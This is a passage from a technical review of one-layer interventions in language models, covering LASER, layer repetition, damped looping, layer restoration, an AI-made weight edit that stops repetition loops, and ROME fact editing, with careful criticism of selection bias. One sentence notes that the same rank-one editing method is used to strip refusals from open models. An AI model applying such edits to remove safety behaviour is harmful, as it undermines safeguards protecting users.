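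Some gains on the two-label tasks may come from a similar bias towards one label. RoBERTa and GPT-J both scored exactly 37.1 percent on epistemic reasoning before any edit, which suggests that both always gave the same label. Always giving the other label would then score 62.9 percent. Llama-2 scored 63.4 percent after the edit, so its gain of 18.6 points, its largest on any task, may be mostly a switch from the rarer label to the more common one. On TruthfulQA, Llama-2 rose to 56.2 percent, the same score RoBERTa had with and without LASER.

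GPT-J could not have reached 97.5 percent accuracy on gender by always giving the same label. The edit made the correct label less probable on average, which raised the loss from 3.86 to 4.20, but accuracy rose because the wrong label's probability usually fell further. This looks more like removing a bias than adding information about the biographies.

### Later tests of LASER

A follow-up by a team that includes Sharma makes the search cheaper. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025), in *Compress to Impress*, compute how the task loss responds to each singular value. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to W, the answer for component i is

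$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma_i} = u_i^{\top} G\, v_i$$

This number shows whether shrinking the component would lower the loss, and one backward pass gives it for every matrix. The researchers then try only the most promising matrices. They also split a matrix into blocks of rows and simplify each block separately. Using 100 examples to compute the gradients and compare candidates, they report accuracy gains of up to 24.6 points and speed-ups of up to 52 times. But the models are again GPT-J and RoBERTa, so this extends the original finding without testing it on newer models. *TensorLLM* (2025) supports the finding only indirectly. Its own method compresses attention weights, and accuracy rose for three models on all four datasets tested. The paper tests LASER in a separate comparison, alone and combined with the new method, so the reported gains are not evidence for LASER.

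*Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) removed small components from selected layers of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, with much worse results. Removing them only from MLP matrices caused average damage of 15.3 on five reasoning tasks, compared with 2.0 for a control that used matched random matrices. Perplexity rose by only 0.14, so a check on ordinary text would have missed most of the harm.

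This contradicts the idea that small components are generally noise, but it doesn't refute LASER. The experiment changed several layers, and it did not select the most helpful of several hundred edits for each task. Even in GPT-J, cutting MLP matrices made answers on CounterFact worse in the earlier layers and better only from about layer 20. LASER's gains come from the best edit a search can find, and an edit chosen without that search is likely to do harm.

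### Running a layer again

Repetition leaves the weights alone and changes only the order of execution. If a layer turns x into x + F(x), where F(x) is everything its attention and MLP parts add, then running it twice gives

$$x \;\rightarrow\; x + F(x) \;\rightarrow\; x + F(x) + F\big(x + F(x)\big)$$

Running a layer twice feeds the output of the first pass into the second, so the second pass makes a different change. In a 64-layer model, one extra pass adds about 1.6 percent to the computation.

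David Noel Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy II*, calls repeating layers RYS, for "Repeat Your Self". In 2024, his version of Qwen2-72B that ran seven middle layers twice reached first place on a public leaderboard. He concluded from this work that repeating a single layer almost never helps. His explanation was that the middle layers work in groups, so repeating one is like repeating one step of a recipe.

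In March 2026 he returned to the question with Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. He repeated one layer at a time, running it two to eight times, which gave 448 settings. He tested each setting on 16 maths questions, such as cube roots of large numbers, and 16 emotional-intelligence questions, in which the model estimates how strongly a character feels certain emotions. He also searched over repeats of blocks of consecutive layers and combinations of those blocks. He then retested 397 of the best settings from these searches, including 97 single-layer repeats, on 120 maths and 139 emotional-intelligence questions.

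The table shows changes from the unmodified model. In the first search, that model scored 0.876 on maths and 0.739 on emotional intelligence.

| Setting | Extra layers run | Questions | Maths | Emotional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10, three times | 2 | 16 + 16 | +0.077 | +0.007 |
| Layer 27, twice | 1 | 16 + 16 | −0.041 | +0.013 |
| Layer 33, twice | 1 | 120 + 139 | +0.018 | +0.095 |
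| Layers 26 to 33, twice | 8 | 120 + 139 | +0.028 | +0.101 |

In the first search, layer 10 had the best combined score among single-layer settings, and layer 27 had the best emotional-intelligence score. Neither was on the final efficiency frontier, the set of settings that no smaller setting beats. The frontier consisted of layer 33 alone, layers 31 to 33, layers 30 to 34, and layers 26 to 33. Running layer 33 twice gave 87 percent of the combined gain from running layers 26 to 33 twice.

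If this result holds, it is good support for the premise that changing one layer can come close to changing several. It also conflicts somewhat with Ng's earlier statement, though the model is different and "almost never" allows for exceptions. However, layer 33 did not stand out before the retest. In the first search, which used 16 questions, no single-layer repeat raised the emotional-intelligence score by more than 0.013. On the 139 questions, running layer 33 twice raised it by 0.095, at least seven times its gain on the first 16.

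Repeating blocks of consecutive layers that include layer 33 gave more consistent gains. Running layers 29 to 33 twice gained 0.098 on the first 16 emotional-intelligence questions, close to what similar blocks gained on the 139 retest questions. This is fairly good evidence that repeating this part of the model helps with such questions. The evidence that repeating layer 33 alone is enough comes only from the retest, and Ng picked that setting from 397 by their scores on the same questions. Testing it on a third set of questions would settle whether layer 33 alone is enough.

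*One Layer, +12%*, a post on the hobbyist blog Austin's Nerdy Things, tested a smaller model, the 36-layer Qwen3-4B. It tried all 667 ways of repeating one block of consecutive layers, using Ng's small set of 32 questions. Of 35 single-layer repeats, 14 beat the baseline. The best, repeating layer 21, raised the combined score by 12 percent, from 1.054 to 1.179. The author suggests that layers in small models are less specialised, so repeating one is enough.

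The contrast with the larger model is weaker than it looks. The post reports a gain of 1.5 percent for layer 33 of Ng's model, but that figure appears to be the increase in model size. The count of 14 out of 35 settings above the baseline is also unimpressive, because chance alone would put about half of them there if repeating a layer made no real difference.

### How much the best of many settings overstates

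In the hobbyist sweep, the model gave identical answers on repeated runs, so its author saw no need for further tests of variance. This rules out randomness in the answers, but a different layer might have scored highest on another set of 32 questions.

We can calculate how large this effect is. Suppose none of 35 settings has a real effect, and the measured changes are independent draws from a bell curve around zero. Let z be a number of standard errors, where one standard error is the typical size of the luck in one measurement. If Φ(z) is the probability that one setting scores below z, the probability that all 35 do is

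$$P(\text{best of } 35 < z) = \Phi(z)^{35}$$

This equals one half when Φ(z) is about 0.980, or z = 2.06. The average of the best score is slightly higher, at about 2.1. So the best of 35 useless settings will typically look two standard errors better than the baseline, which would count as significant if it were the only setting tested. With 448 useless settings, the best will typically look about three standard errors better.

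The blog gives no standard error, so this estimate uses invented but reasonable numbers. If repeating a layer typically raises or lowers the score on a maths question by 0.2 and on an emotional-intelligence question by 0.1, the averages over 16 questions of each kind have standard errors of 0.05 and 0.025, and their sum has a standard error of about 0.056. The best of 35 useless settings would then show a gain of about 0.12 by chance, close to layer 21's gain of 0.126.

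This calculation exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the changes are not independent. If all settings share half the variance, the expected lead of the best one falls from 2.1 standard errors to about 1.5. Some repeats also actually reduce performance, so fewer settings could come first by chance. And the blog's top eight layers include 19, 20, 21 and 22, a cluster that noise alone would be less likely to produce. Repeating layer 21 may well help a little, but 12 percent is not a fair estimate of the gain.

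Ng's own figures show the shrinkage on a larger scale. His best setting in the first search repeated four separate runs of layers and had a combined gain of 0.240. In the retest, none of the 397 settings gained more than 0.129. Part of this drop of almost half may come from the new maths questions, which are a different mix, but a drop this large is also a risk when picking the best of thousands of trials on 32 questions.

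Reusing examples also makes a selection method look better than it is. *Which Signal Should Select a Compressed LLM?* (2026) studied models that were retrained after some of their original parts were replaced with ones that need fewer computing resources. It measured how often accuracy after a short retraining correctly predicted which of two candidates would end up better. When the early and final measurements used the same examples, the prediction was right for 96 to 100 percent of the clear-cut pairs. With separate halves of the examples, it was still useful but was right for only 85 to 94 percent.

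Testing the best-scoring change on fresh examples, as Sharma and colleagues did for LASER, takes little compute because only the model with that change and the unmodified model need to be run on them.

### Repeating layers in smaller steps

Two controlled studies in 2026 tested the effect of repeating layers on standard benchmarks, mostly using blocks of several consecutive layers. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) repeated part of Gemma-2-2B three times and tried every pair of start and end layers. On WinoGrande, a test of what a pronoun refers to, every setting scored below the unmodified model, and some scored almost at chance.

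Averaging the outputs of the successive passes removed the damage, but the gains beyond that were very small. The two Gemma-2 models improved on 10 of 12 model-benchmark combinations, but by at most one percentage point, and most of the gains were within the error bars. Llama-3-8B improved on two of five benchmarks. Random noise of the same size as the change from looping did worse than looping in most cases, so the extra passes probably do something more useful than randomly perturbing the activations.

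Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, explain why plain repetition tends to hurt. They treat a layer as one step along a path, as in the numerical solution of a differential equation. Running the layer twice takes the residual stream two steps along the path, but the later layers were trained on inputs that had taken one. Their alternative is to take K smaller steps that add up to about one full step:

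$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{1}{K}F(x_k)$$

Suppose x is a single number, 4, and the layer adds half of its input. One ordinary pass gives 4 + 2 = 6. Two plain passes give 6 + 3 = 9, which is far from anything the later layers received in training. Two half-steps give 4 + 1 = 5 and then 5 + 1.25 = 6.25, which is close to the usual 6 even though the layer has run twice. The final recipe goes further in this direction and blends the result with the layer's ordinary output.

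Chen, Li and colleagues varied the number of middle layers looped in Qwen3-1.7B-Base and measured the average change over 16 tasks, in percentage points. Each loop made two half-steps.

| Layers in the loop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 | All 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.21 | +0.55 | −0.82 | −0.63 | −27.73 |

Looping a single layer produced only a third of the gain from looping four, while looping six was worse than looping none. Even the single-layer gain is doubtful, because the researchers warn that the 16-task average is unreliable for differences below one point.

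Damping matters less for two passes than the theory suggests. Running the same four layers twice gained 0.51 points without damping and 0.55 with it. The difference appears with more passes. Without damping, four passes lowered Qwen3-0.6B's score by about 10 points, and six lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score by almost 18. Running a single layer twice may therefore be safe without any correction, but running it eight times is risky.

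The same study includes a clear example of the selection problem. Two choices of layers beat the standard choice on the 16-task average but lowered scores on MMLU, a much larger test of general knowledge. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, layers 8 to 11 gained 1.33 points on the 16 tasks and lost 1.21 on MMLU. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, layers 7 to 10 gained 0.92 and lost 1.38. To their credit, Chen, Li and colleagues left these settings out of their main results.

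The paper's headline gains warrant some caution. It describes one recipe with no tuning for individual benchmarks, but an appendix describes a search over about 720 combinations of setting, model and benchmark, and the looped layers differ between benchmarks for the same model. The largest gain, 2.64 points for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test, is therefore partly due to selecting the best of many results.

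The test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct gives a fairer estimate because the researchers chose layers 22 to 24 in advance. Accuracy rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on eight benchmarks and fell by 1.5 points on a ninth, GPQA-Diamond. The full suite had 19 tasks, but the detailed results list only those on which at least one of two versions of the method improved the score. Since repeating three layers chosen in advance added about a point at most, even on these selected tasks, a claim that repeating one layer gives a 12 percent gain needs strong evidence.

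### Putting the pre-trained weights back

Selective Layer Restoration also changes a run of layers, but it aims to reduce the repetitive answers that post-training tends to cause. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. If a post-trained model is asked for a joke 32 times, many of the jokes will be alike. Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, copy the weights from before post-training back into some of the layers and keep the post-trained weights in the rest. The new model is no larger or slower than the old one, but the method works only if the developer has released both versions.

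To choose the layers, Zhang and colleagues use a task where variety is easy to measure. They ask the model for a random number or letter within a given range, such as a whole number from 0 to 5, and read off the probability of each possible answer. Quality is the total probability of valid answers. Variety is the entropy of the probabilities among the valid ones:

$$D = -\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln p(v)$$

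A model that assigns equal probability to each of the six numbers scores ln 6, or 1.79. A model that puts 90 percent on one number and 2 percent on each of the others scores 0.49. The researchers choose the run of consecutive layers that gives the most variety while keeping quality above 90 percent of the post-trained model's.

The search picked 6 layers in Llama-3.1-8B, 11 in Gemma-2-9B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B, all near or after the middle of the model. On poems, stories and jokes, restoring these layers raised output variety by 42.5 percent on average and lowered quality, as judged by another model, by 2.1 percent. On questions with many correct answers, such as naming a national park, the models gave far more of the possible answers, while the share of correct responses fell by 1.8 percent. They also solved more of the school maths problems that the post-trained model had failed at its first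 attempt, however many tries were allowed.

These results don't have the same selection problem, because the researchers chose the layers using random numbers and letters and tested them on quite different tasks. In one control, they blended the old and new weights throughout the model. This raised variety in creative writing by 27.3 percent and lowered quality by 6.0 percent, a smaller gain and a larger loss than from restoring the chosen layers. In another, restoring the same number of layers at the very start of the model changed little, and restoring that many at the very end sometimes did harm, most clearly in Qwen.

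So the location matters, and changing part of the model can work better than changing all of it. The results are less encouraging for a single layer. Variety rose steadily as Zhang and colleagues restored more layers from a given starting point. Their selection rule allowed a run of one layer, but the shortest run it selected had six. Because the rule selects for the most variety that quality permits, it would miss a single layer that increased variety slightly with almost no loss of quality. A developer who wants only slightly more varied answers would have to test that case separately.

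## A worked case: stopping repetition loops in a small model

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired Alibaba's Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with 24 layers, by editing its weights. When the small model reasons at length, it tends to repeat lines such as "Wait, let me reconsider" until it runs out of tokens. Astra changed 0.016 percent of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition maths problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 percent.

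Astra edited two layers, 15 and 19. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) lists the main tests from Astra's search. Those tests and Barry's own variants all edit both layers, so they don't show what either layer would do alone. The case is still informative about one-layer changes because the mechanism is simple enough to follow exactly, and because other researchers have since reduced the same looping by changing other parts of the model, in one study a single layer.

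### Finding the loop direction and editing the columns

Qwen3.5-0.8B's repetition loops occur in its thinking mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's task was to make the model better at maths, and that its instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem without explaining how to fix it. Astra could inspect and change the weights in Python but could not use gradients. It could also run up to 50 forward passes, each on a whole batch of practice problems or texts.

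Barry reconstructs the method from the published logs:

1. Astra composed eight short texts in four pairs. One text in each pair reasons productively, and the other follows the same reasoning but gets stuck repeating itself.
2. It ran all eight texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at one layer for every token.
3. It took the difference in means, looping minus productive, and scaled it to length 1. This is the loop direction, u.
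4. It changed the last weight matrix of the MLP in layers 15 and 19 so that the MLP would push against u.

The fourth step needs some notation. Inside the MLP, each token has 3,584 hidden activations, h₁, h₂, and so on. The last matrix, W, has one column of 1,024 numbers for each of them, and the MLP adds a weighted sum of those columns to the residual stream:

$$Wh = \sum_j h_j\,w_j$$

The number uᵀw_j measures how much of column w_j points along the loop direction. Astra subtracted a multiple of that part:

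$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \alpha\,(u^{\top}w_j)\,u$$

If a column's component along u was a, it is now a − αa, because u has length 1. Setting α = 1 removes the component, while α = 6 changes it to −5a, which is five times as large and points the opposite way. The rest of the column stays the same. In two dimensions, with u = (1, 0), the column (0.2, 0.7) becomes (0, 0.7) at α = 1 and (−1, 0.7) at α = 6.

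Astra compared several versions on maths practice problems:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
| Random direction instead of u | 12.5 |
| α = 1 in all columns | 33 |
| α = 2 in all columns | 43 |
| α = 3 in all columns | 48 |
| α = 6 in 64 columns per layer | 55 |

The random direction did almost nothing, so the gain depends on u and not just on disturbing the two layers. Reversing the component worked better than removing it. The last step, from 48 to 55 percent, is harder to interpret because it changed both the number of columns and the strength. Astra also tested each version on a fresh batch of problems, so part of the difference may come from the batch.

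The final version edits the 64 columns in each layer that wrote the most along u on looping text, for a total of 131,072 weights at 1,024 per column. By Barry's count, Astra took 15 minutes to find u and about 8 hours to find the columns and the strength. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that the whole run took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours spent waiting through a service outage.

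Takehi and colleagues then tested the finished edit on standard benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Percent | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval | 21.0 | 62.3 |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the 32,768-token limit | 93.0 | 33.1 |

Astra had chosen the edit using separate practice problems, so picking the best version doesn't inflate these scores. Others have reported similar scores. Barry measured a rise from 7.0 to 50.9 percent on MATH-500. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, got 52.1 percent from the public copy of the edited model, counting only answers that were finished and correct.

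### Why this weight edit is a form of steering

Every edited column changes by a multiple of the same vector, u. Write v_j for that multiple, so that v_j = −α(uᵀw_j) for an edited column and 0 for any other. Placing the changes to all the columns side by side gives a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is u_i v_j, which is the product of a column vector and a row vector:

$$\Delta W = u\,v^{\top}$$

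The edited MLP therefore computes

$$(W + \Delta W)\,h = Wh + u\,(v^{\top}h) = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u$$

The edited layer adds everything it added before, plus v·h times the loop direction u, where v is now a list of 3,584 multipliers, one per column. This makes u the steering vector and v·h the steering strength, which changes from token to token, whereas ordinary activation steering uses a fixed strength. The edit has the same form as a rank-1 LoRA, but Astra built it without gradient training.

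For the edited columns, v·h is −6 times what those columns would have written along u. If they would have written 0.10 at one token and 0.02 at another, the edit adds −0.60 and −0.12, so the correction is larger at tokens where the columns push harder towards looping.

Measurements on the real model agree with this. TabbyML's interactive demonstration, *Weight-Space Playground*, shows a push 2 to 4 times larger inside loops than elsewhere in the same run, though it covers only four looping runs. Syed found that the edited columns wrote 56 percent more along u in layer 15, and 42 percent more in layer 19, during looping reasoning than during finished reasoning. The push is therefore weaker, but still present, during productive reasoning.

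Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion and call the edit a special case of context-dependent activation steering, which makes it less novel than first suggested. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) points out that people already use nearly the same method to strip refusals from open models, and that a competent researcher would have tried it here. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) objects that Astra relied on Python and on running the model, so the result doesn't show that it can understand a language model by reading the raw numbers. Both objections concern Astra's abilities and don't bear on the effect of the edit.

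### Choosing the strength by calculation

Once the edit has the form uvᵀ, most of Astra's eight-hour search comes down to choosing v. Barry replaced it with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints. He labelled tokens from the model's own reasoning as looping or productive, recorded h for each, and asked for the smallest v that pushes looping tokens by at least δ away from u and moves productive tokens by at most ε:

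$$\min_v \sum_j |v_j| \quad \text{subject to} \quad v\cdot h \le -\delta \ \text{(looping)}, \qquad |v\cdot h| \le \varepsilon \ \text{(productive)}$$

No v satisfies all the constraints on real data, so the program allows violations at a price.

Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries of v to exactly zero, which leaves those columns unedited. Suppose there are two hidden activations, with h = (2, 1) at a looping token and (0.1, 1) at a productive one, and let δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. The best solution is v = (−0.5, 0), which pushes the looping token by −1 and the productive token by only −0.05, and leaves the second column unchanged.

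Barry kept eight columns per layer and tuned the program on 128 problems, which he did not use for the final scores. The scores here are in percent.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, u from the model's own loops | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

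(Astra's count is below 131,072 because rounding erased some changes.) The linear program matches Astra's edit while changing an eighth as many weights, and each solution takes about a minute to compute. The edit in the last row also doesn't need the texts Astra wrote. Barry found its direction with a simple repetition detector, and the edit lowered the MATH-500 score by about four points. But all of these edits use the two layers Astra picked, so they don't replace the search for a layer.

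Wang and colleagues kept Astra's u and trained the vector that sets the strength, which they call a sensing vector. This improved on the original edit. They also found that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a substantially better direction than the model's real output. Barry's results on maths show a similar pattern, though the gap is modest, and there is no gap on IFEval.

### Stopping the loops from other layers

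If the fault sat in layers 15 and 19, an edit elsewhere should do little. Three other groups of edits suggest otherwise.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) came closest to a one-layer test in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, where they had Astra repeat the maths task on the same model in three independent searches. Each time, Astra edited only the final MLP matrix in layer 23, the model's last layer.

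| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023, all in one column | +29.45 |
| 2 | 1,037,572 | +5.00 |
| 3 | 1,981,083 | +27.30 |

In the first search, the score rose from 8.35 to 37.80 percent. A change to one layer can therefore remove much of this fault, which supports the first premise of the case for one-layer changes. Editing one column is again a rank-one change. It adds a fixed vector multiplied by one hidden neuron's activation, which sets the steering strength.

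The searches varied in success, however, and their average gain was about 21 points, so 29 points is a poor estimate of what the next one-layer search would achieve. Astra's original edit to two layers gained 40 points, but this doesn't prove that two layers are better, because each search stopped at whatever edit it happened to find.

Layer 23 is the last layer, so an edit there acts almost directly on the next-token scores (logits). *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports an even larger gain from edits at the very end of the model. Kundu gave the task to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised MATH-500 from 6.7 to 58.1 percent with 50 forward passes. It rescaled the final normalisation and changed the logits of "Wait" and of the marker that ends the thinking. The rescaling shrinks all the logits, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, the setting that controls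 how random the choice of token is. Rescaling alone gave 20.9 to 22.1 percent on MATH-500 and nearly all of the gain on IFEval.

Syed instead used ordinary gradient training, but updated only the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients. He trained them on correct answers that the model itself had written with thinking off. About two thirds of these weights were in four columns in layers 0, 1 and 2, and the hidden activations that multiply those columns hardly change from token to token. This makes v·h in the formula above nearly constant, so the weight edit behaves like a fixed steering vector.

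He checked this by training only those four columns, then imitating their effect with one constant vector added in each of the three layers and no weight edit. On 96 MATH-500 problems with a limit of 4,096 tokens, the constant vectors gave 45.8 percent, the weight edit 42.7 percent and the original model 11.5 percent. Evidently, the strength of the change doesn't have to depend on the input to stop these loops, at least when the changes come early in the model.

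Syed also tried to fit the whole change into one layer by packing the three vectors into a single column in layer 0. Accuracy on the full 500 problems fell to about 21 percent, compared with about 45 percent for the edit spread over three layers. But Syed had trained the vectors to work together at different depths, so a vector trained for layer 0 alone might do better.

In TabbyML's measurements on the same looping text, the neurons feeding the edited columns of layer 19 were about half as active in the edited model as in the original. When the text is fixed, their activity depends only on the layers below, so the drop must come from the edit to layer 15. Four recorded loops can't show whether editing layer 15 alone would end the loops.

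### How dependable the search is

Takehi and colleagues also ran the search with smaller budgets, once for each budget.

| Forward passes allowed | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (%) | 12.3 | 14.1 | 48.1 |
| Answers that hit the limit (%) | 87.2 | 86.4 | 33.1 |
| IFEval (%) | 49.0 | 39.9 | 62.3 |

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, observes that IFEval scores fell between 10 and 25 passes, and that single runs can't show how much a second run would differ. The jump at 50 passes may reflect the larger budget or a lucky search. Kundu's results rose steadily with budget, from 51.4 to 55.2 to 58.1 percent, so ten passes can be enough when the search tries the right kind of edit.

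Hu and colleagues tested the approach more widely, in 16 searches covering seven benchmarks and two models. In six searches, Astra kept the original weights because no edit produced a confirmed improvement. The larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, had little room to improve. It already scored 97.7 percent on MATH-500, and its largest gain on any benchmark was about 3 points.

### Removing an obstacle and adding an ability

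An edit removes an obstacle if it lets a model give answers it could already produce under other conditions, such as different settings or a different prompt. It adds an ability if the edited model can solve problems that the original can't solve under any such conditions. Both kinds of edit raise a benchmark score, but only adding an ability makes the model more capable.

For a model that loops, it helps to split the score into two factors:

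$$P(\text{finished and correct}) = P(\text{finished}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{finished})$$

In Syed's test of Astra's edit, the factors were 67.8 and 76.8 percent, which multiply to give the score of 52.1. The original model hit the limit on 93 percent of problems, so it could not have scored above 7 percent by this count. Finishing more answers could therefore raise the score substantially on its own. Takehi and colleagues likewise say that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

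On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the MATH-500 score only from 6.8 percent to at most 7.7 percent, and Claude's edits in Kundu's replication didn't help. We would expect this if the method works by removing obstacles such as loops, but Gemma is also a much weaker model and may be harder to improve.

Turning off thinking gives a more direct test because it avoids the loops without changing the weights. It is also the default for Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose documentation warns about loops in thinking mode. Takehi and colleagues did not compare their edit with this or other simple remedies. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that a user named Carlos Toledo ran the original model the next day with thinking off and the same token limit. It scored 44.0 to 51.7 percent, depending on how one counts answers, and only 6 of 2,000 answers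 hit the limit. The edited model's score of 48.1 percent falls within that range.

With thinking off, the model has no loops for the edit to stop, and the edit didn't help. Jonathan Coletti's replication, which Novaknown also describes, found the edited model 2.2 points worse than the original on MATH-500, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.1 to 4.3 points worse. Syed found a drop from 41.0 to 37.2 percent, which could be chance. Takehi and colleagues correctly reply that turning thinking off "does not fix the weights", but someone who only wants correct answers from this model could get about as many without the edit by leaving thinking off, which is the default.

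Takehi and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 in thinking mode, where the documentation recommends 1.0 for most tasks. The lower temperature probably also caused some of the original looping, given how much Kundu gained from rescaling alone.

Some edited models do better than the original with thinking off. Kundu's best edit reached 58.1 percent. Syed reached 62.2 percent by taking Astra's edit and adding a larger gradient edit of 139,750 weights at half strength, though he chose that strength by comparing three on MATH-500 itself. He suggests that Astra's edit may improve how the model reasons, while his own makes it stop once it has finished.

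The edits could raise scores without adding a new ability, because long reasoning usually helps with maths and loops had kept this model from using it well. A higher token limit helps Astra's edit in particular. In Syed's test, the model with that edit scored 6.7 percent when answers had to finish within 4,096 tokens, 27.5 percent within 16,384 and 52.1 percent at the full limit. A better test for new ability would sample the original model many times on each problem, with and without thinking, and check whether the edited model solves any that the original never does.

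Other kinds of weight edits come closer to adding an ability. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon edited Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to perform simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, without examples in the prompt. Accuracy averaged 82.5 percent for the completed edits, compared with 14.4 percent for the unedited models without examples and 88.5 percent with 16 examples. Since examples alone produced good answers, most of these edits probably made the models do without examples what they could already do. A possible exception is the last-letter task, where an edit to the smaller model reached 99.3 percent, compared with 68.5 percent with examples, although a better prompt might have closed some of that gap. In the larger model, an unfinished edit for the same task also scored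 99 percent, but it raised perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000, which means the model could no longer predict ordinary text.

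## Choosing the layer, and how many layers to change

Edits in several different parts of Qwen3.5-0.8B reduced its looping, so the exact layer mattered little there. It matters more in other cases. LASER's best layer varies by task, and a steering vector that works at one layer can fail a few layers away. The case for one-layer changes depends on people being able to find the right layer with reasonable effort. Researchers have looked for it by tracing where a model stores information, by trying every layer, and by predicting it from the prompt. Some have avoided the choice by changing many layers at once.

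### Locating a fact in order to edit it

If a model stores a fact in one layer, that layer seems the obvious place to change it. The best-known version of this argument comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), the paper that introduced ROME. It finds the layer by causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the method with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

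1. Run the model normally and record its activations. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the original activations at one token, in one layer or a few neighbouring ones, and see how much of the probability returns.

The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

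$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If restoring one layer raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, the effect at that layer would be about 0.51. A large effect means the restored activations carry much of what the model needs to answer.

On average, early and middle MLPs had the largest effects, so ROME edits an MLP in that region, by default at layer 6 of 28 in GPT-J. It adds a rank-one matrix to the MLP's last weight matrix, the same form as Astra's edit against looping. In the ROME paper's tests across layers and tokens, edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers. The paper presents this match with the measured effects as evidence that the facts are stored there.

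That comparison used averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

The tracing effect barely predicted how easily a fact could be edited. At layer 6, facts with a larger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit, with a correlation of −0.13, and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

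Those two figures overstate the contrast. ROME scored above 96 percent on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. But the paper also tests three other editing methods and four other aims, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In those tests the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points even though much more variance remained unexplained. Tracing helped most when the aim was to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, a task that closely imitates tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

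Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override contributions from earlier or later layers. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough change towards "Sweden" in one layer can outweigh what several others add in favour of "Spain". Tracing shows which activations carry a fact, but choosing a layer to edit requires knowing where a change would most affect the answer.

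For short factual prompts in GPT-J and GPT2-XL, where a fact is located is a poor guide to where to edit it. The choice of layer still matters a great deal, and tracing may have pointed to a useful region on average. Some researchers now skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, edits moral judgements by applying ROME at the default layer in the EasyEdit toolkit. This saves work, but a layer that works for facts about cities may not work for moral judgements.

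### Looking at the model after an edit

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, accept the objection to tracing and study models after an edit has succeeded. For each attention or MLP part, they compute how much its output c raises the log-probability of a token y when added to the residual stream h:

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

This score was compared before and after editing with four methods on GPT2-XL and Llama-2-7B. After successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most to promoting the new answer, and attention and MLPs together suppressed the old one.

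ROME shows the same pattern, even though it changes an MLP at layer 5 of Llama-2-7B, well before most of those attention layers. This is good evidence that changing one layer can change behaviour that depends on layers far from it.

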